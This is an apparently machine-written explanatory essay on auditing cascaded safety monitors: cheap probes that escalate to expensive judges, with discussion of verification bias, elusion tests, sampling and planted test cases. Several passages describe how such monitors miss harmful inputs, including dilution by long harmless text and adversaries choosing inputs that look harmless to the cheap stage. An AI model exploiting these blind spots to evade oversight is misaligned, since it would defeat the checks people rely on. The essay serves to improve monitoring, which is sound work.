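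Harmless text in a long input can dilute the signal, as it did for the Gemini probes that average over tokens. Lowering the threshold would escalate most long prompts, so the remedy is a cheap judge that combines its token scores differently. Random checks are useful if the auditor samples long inputs separately and uses a judge that can find a short harmful passage in them.

Effects that cancel can make a gradient estimate far too small. This puts the component near the bottom of the list, where an auditor working down from the top may never reach it. Effects can also cancel between prompts. If patching a component raises the score by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, the average is zero, so Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates instead. Cancellation within a prompt calls for a better estimate, such as GradDrop. Random checks take less compute here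 than elsewhere because one rerun can patch many components together.

A cheap test may also measure something other than what the auditor wants to know. Detection, for example, gave a low score to the feature that makes a model write about reputation. Torrielli and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier work that sampled eight evenly spaced tokens per transcript. The descriptions at these arbitrary positions were mostly about the text's format. If the cheap score is unrelated to what the auditor wants to know, lowering the threshold is no better than adding items at random. The auditor then needs a different cheap test, and random checks help only if the checker measures the right property.

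People who want to get past a cheap stage can choose inputs that look harmless to it. A lower threshold then helps only until they adapt, while a cheap judge that they cannot test against helps for longer. Random checks find few of these inputs if they are rare.

### Misses that both judges share

Suppose the cheap stage of a one-sided cascade catches 90 of 100 bad items, and the expensive judge would catch 95 if it saw them all. The number of bad items the whole cascade catches depends on how many of the same items both would miss.

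| | Full overlap | Independent misses | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad items that both judges miss | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad items that the cascade catches | 90 | 85.5 | 85 |
| Of the 10 that the cheap stage loses, how many the expensive judge would recognize | 5 | 9.5 | 10 |

If each judge's recall is fixed, a one-sided cascade loses fewer items when both judges miss the same ones, because an item missed by both counts as only one loss. Shared errors do more harm in a cascade that escalates doubtful items to get better answers, because the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes.

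In a one-sided cascade, overlap makes an auditor overestimate the cheap stage's recall if the auditor uses the expensive judge to check the rejected items. With full overlap, that judge recognizes only five of the ten bad items the cheap stage rejected. The auditor then knows of 95 bad items, 90 of which the cheap stage caught, and estimates the stage's recall at 94.7% instead of 90%.

Results on graded texts suggest that this effect can be large. Rao and Callison-Burch grouped Jev's wrong verdicts by confidence. In the most confident group, the language models repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of the errors, depending on the set of texts. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, they would have repeated 33.6% to 63.7%. An auditor who used those models to check Jev's most confident verdicts would have confirmed at least four in five of the wrong ones. Combining several such judges is unlikely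 to solve this, because a group's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member's. People, or a judge that reads different evidence, would be a better check.

### Verification bias

A cascade's ordinary records contain no second verdict on the items the cheap stage rejected, so any recall computed from them is too high. In the earlier example of a million items, the cheap stage escalates 90 of the 100 bad items and the expensive judge catches 85.5 of those. Even if people label every escalated item correctly, they find only 90 bad items. The cheap stage's recall then appears to be 100% instead of 90%, and the whole cascade's appears to be 95% instead of 85.5%.

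*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system in which this happens easily. The system estimates how many of a customer's records meet a criterion written in plain language. In the underlying cascade, Jev scores the records and a language model judges those that score at least 0.10. Records below 0.10 count as a "no" without further examination. In a rescoring of 1.66 million record-criterion pairs, 83% scored below 0.10, and 99.58% of these had a "no" on file.

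That very low rate doesn't measure how many rejected records the judge would have accepted, since most of those verdicts probably exist only because the record had also scored below 0.10 the first time. The 0.42% with a "yes" must have reached the judge earlier, presumably with a higher score. They make up about 4% of all the "yes" verdicts, which shows that small changes in a score can determine whether a matching record is ever judged. None of this affects the system's stated aim, which is to predict the cascade's own count.

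Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients who screen positive are more likely to get the definitive test than patients who screen negative. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving out patients who never had the definitive test makes recall, which doctors call sensitivity, look too high. The problem used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

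Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The last column scales the biopsy results up to all the patients in the row.

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found | Estimated number with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7 |
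| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The scaled figures give 66.7 out of 116.7, or 57%.

This correction assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. A cascade's operator can meet this assumption by choosing at random which rejected items to check. Following up user complaints would not work, because the conversations people complain about are not typical.

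The correction is also unstable when the checks find few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cases of disease, the corrected recall would be 77%, compared with 87% for one case and 100% for none. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%, and Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 moved its recall of 65% by only three percentage points.

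Corrected estimates can still be imprecise in a large study if few patients have the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test and the true AUROC was 0.750. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, about as wide a range as a study of 100 patients would give if all had the test.

Giving the two groups different tests causes another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* mentions a study of blood clots in the lung in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an angiogram, and the researchers judged the other 74 by a different standard. If patients with positive results get a better test than the rest, both recall and the false positive rate can look better than they are. The same could happen in a cascade if experts review the escalated items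 while the rejected ones get only a quick automatic check.

### Elusion tests

Lawyers face the same problem when they search hundreds of thousands of emails for evidence they must hand to the other side. They read a random sample of the documents that their search did not return or that reviewers judged irrelevant. This is called an elusion test, and the share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate.

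Deal Genius ran such a test in a 2023 patent dispute with O2COOL. It read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its discard pile and found two that were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, the court's special master, applied that rate to the pile, which had since grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. With only two finds, the estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 70 to 2,000 documents.

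At O2COOL's request, Deal Genius then searched the pile for documents that mentioned fans, necks and either of two people. It found 28, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro took this as reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered Deal Genius to review another 50 documents from a broader search. The order was sensible, but the sample may not have been faulty, because a perfectly random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about 89% of the time. Someone who knows what to look for can find a small cluster by reviewing far fewer documents than random sampling would require.

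A low elusion rate does not imply high recall. Favro mentions 2% as a benchmark that the two sides might agree on, but adds that they may want to search further when relevant documents are rare. In the million-item example, the cheap stage loses a tenth of the bad items and has an elusion rate of 0.001%. If it caught none of them, the rate would be only about 0.01%.

Sampling only the discards also misses the expensive stage's mistakes. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. In a cascade, that means including the escalated items that the expensive judge cleared, which in the example contain another 4.5 bad items on average.

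The law sets no standard for how much loss is acceptable. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* that US federal courts have addressed what counts as successful discovery too rarely, and too specifically, to give litigants a standard.

### How many random checks are enough

Random sampling becomes burdensome when relevant documents are very rare, as ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* points out. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a share *r* of the rejected items is bad, the chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean sample:

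r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues use a 90% version, which replaces 3 with 2.303, when none of their sampled records reaches the threshold.

In the million-item example, the cheap stage rejects 949,915 items, ten of which are bad. Each check costs 1 unit, the price of one judgment by the expensive judge, and the cascade itself costs 51,085 units.

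| Rejected items checked, with none bad | Number that may still be bad | Cost of the checks, relative to the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 950 | 6% |
| 30,000 | About 95 | 59% |
| 285,000 | About 10 | 5.6 times |

Only 100 of the million items are bad, so 3,000 clean checks provide almost no evidence about recall. Even if the cheap stage had cleared all 100, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 73% of the time.

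The rule of three is slightly too cautious when the sample is a large share of the pile, because each check leaves fewer items unchecked. An exact calculation shows that about 226,000 clean checks are enough to rule out more than ten losses, but they would still cost over four times as much as the cascade.

If the pile contains ten bad items, 285,000 checks will find about three of them on average, and the chance of finding none is only 3%. An auditor who needs a clean sample to show that the cascade lost at most ten items therefore needs a cascade that loses far fewer than ten.

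The checks also need a nearly perfect judge. The expensive judge in the example wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, so it would raise about 285 false alarms in 285,000 checks, and people would have to read them all. Reading only the flagged items would still miss any bad items the judge overlooked.

### Checking some rejected items more often

An auditor can find more losses with the same number of checks by concentrating on rejected items with fairly high cheap scores. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues describe this method in ABae, an earlier system for database queries. ABae scores every record with a cheap model, groups the records by score, and has an expensive model label a random sample from each group. The results then need weighting to allow for the uneven sampling:

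estimated losses = sum over groups of (items in the group × bad items found / items checked)

Suppose eight of the ten lost items are among the 50,000 that scored just below the threshold, and the auditor can afford 10,000 checks.

| Group | Items | Bad items | Checks | Bad items found, on average | Weight of each find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 8 | 9,000 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
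| All lower scores | 899,915 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 900 |

Spreading the 10,000 checks evenly would find only 0.1 bad items on average, so the weighted sample finds about 14 times as many.

The gain is all in the first, higher-scoring group. The two items with very low scores are the confident errors, and the auditor now checks their group less than an even sample would. About one audit in 450 would find one of them and put the group's losses at 900. In the other audits the estimate would be zero, although finding no losses in a sample of 1,000 can't rule out 2,700 in the whole group. Moving checks to the lower-scoring group would fix this, but the auditor would lose the advantage in the higher-scoring one.

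Prediction-powered inference, another method that Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues discuss, has the same difficulty. It adds up the cheap judge's probabilities for every item, then corrects the total using the judge's average error on a labelled sample. Suppose the probabilities for the rejected items add up to 6, and an auditor labels a random 3,000 of those items. If none is bad, the correction is about −6 and the estimate is close to zero. Each bad item in the sample adds 317 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but when bad items are this rare, it still depends on the few that the sample happens to include.

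SignalCount avoids new labels by using logged verdicts to convert Jev's scores into probabilities. On customers whose data the researchers had not used for fitting, its 90% intervals contained the cascade's count 92% of the time. Rare criteria were harder to estimate. With an earlier version of the conversion, the estimates for criteria met by fewer than 1% of records added up to 2.26 times the true total. An auditor can't use this method to measure losses, because it assigns a probability of zero to every record below the threshold.

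### Planted test cases

An auditor can plant known bad items and count how many the cheap stage escalates. If it escalates all *n* of them, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for its recall is 0.025^(1/n), which is 90% for 36 items and 99% for about 370. This takes far less work than searching for rare bad items with random checks, but the result applies only to items like the planted ones.

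*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) used planted cases at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools. Language models there check samples of the products' output for 21 kinds of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis or making false claims. The team collected 570 synthetic examples of severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each kind, and after some changes the judges caught all of them. The lower end of the confidence interval for the share caught is still only 73.5% for the kind with 12 examples, compared with 95.4% for 79 examples.

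Rohlfs and colleagues say that their result does not estimate recall on real failures. They had removed borderline cases, so the set contains only obvious ones. Some of the language models that wrote the examples also serve as judges, and they might catch failures they wrote more easily than real ones. For the four most critical kinds of failure, the team accepted only judges that caught every example, so the 100% score on those kinds follows from how the judges were selected.

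*SCARCE* and similar methods use recall on known failures to correct a count from live data. The formula in *SCARCE* (2026) amounts to

all bad items = bad items flagged / recall on known failures

Dividing the number of bad items the cheap stage flags by its recall on known failures gives an estimate of the total number of bad items. If it flags 90 and its recall on known failures is 90%, the estimate is 100, so it missed 10. But if its recall on live traffic is 60%, there are 150 bad items and it missed 60. The estimate is exact only when recall is the same on live traffic as on known failures, and testing on planted cases can't show whether it is.

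An auditor can make planted cases more informative by building a separate set for each likely cause of loss, for instance by placing the same harmful passage in short and long inputs. Comparing the results would expose dilution even if real examples were too rare to sample. Planted cases would not reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought of.

### When false alarms swamp the reviewers

The problems so far are reasons to escalate more items, but MagicSchool's judges flagged too many. Over six months, they flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second language model re-examined all of these failures and confirmed only 6%. In one case, a vendor's upgrade to a judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time establishing that the products had not become worse.

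The team responded by choosing a judge model for each kind of failure, loosening the written criteria, and running many of the judges up to five times on the same case. A case reaches the main review queue only if every run fails it. Judging stops at the first passing verdict, so most cases need little more than one call.

On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share of flags that were real failures rose from 0.6% to 49%. The number of real failures flagged also rose, from 24 to 43, so the noisy judges had apparently missed some. The team checked the two sets of flags by different methods, which makes the comparison approximate. It also checked only flagged cases, so neither version's miss rate was measured.

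These changes can create new losses. Requiring five failures in a row works like a five-stage cascade. If each run independently caught 90% of real failures, all five would catch only 59%. Runs of the same judge probably make many of the same mistakes, which would make the loss smaller. The new criteria also require the fault to dominate the response for six kinds of failure, none of them among the most critical. For these, a judge should pass a long answer with a single bad sentence.

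Rohlfs and colleagues record cases with split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority list. That list is a good place to look for borderline failures, but a case that passes on the first run never gets a second verdict, so it can't appear there. To find failures the first run missed, staff would have to sample the cases that passed it.
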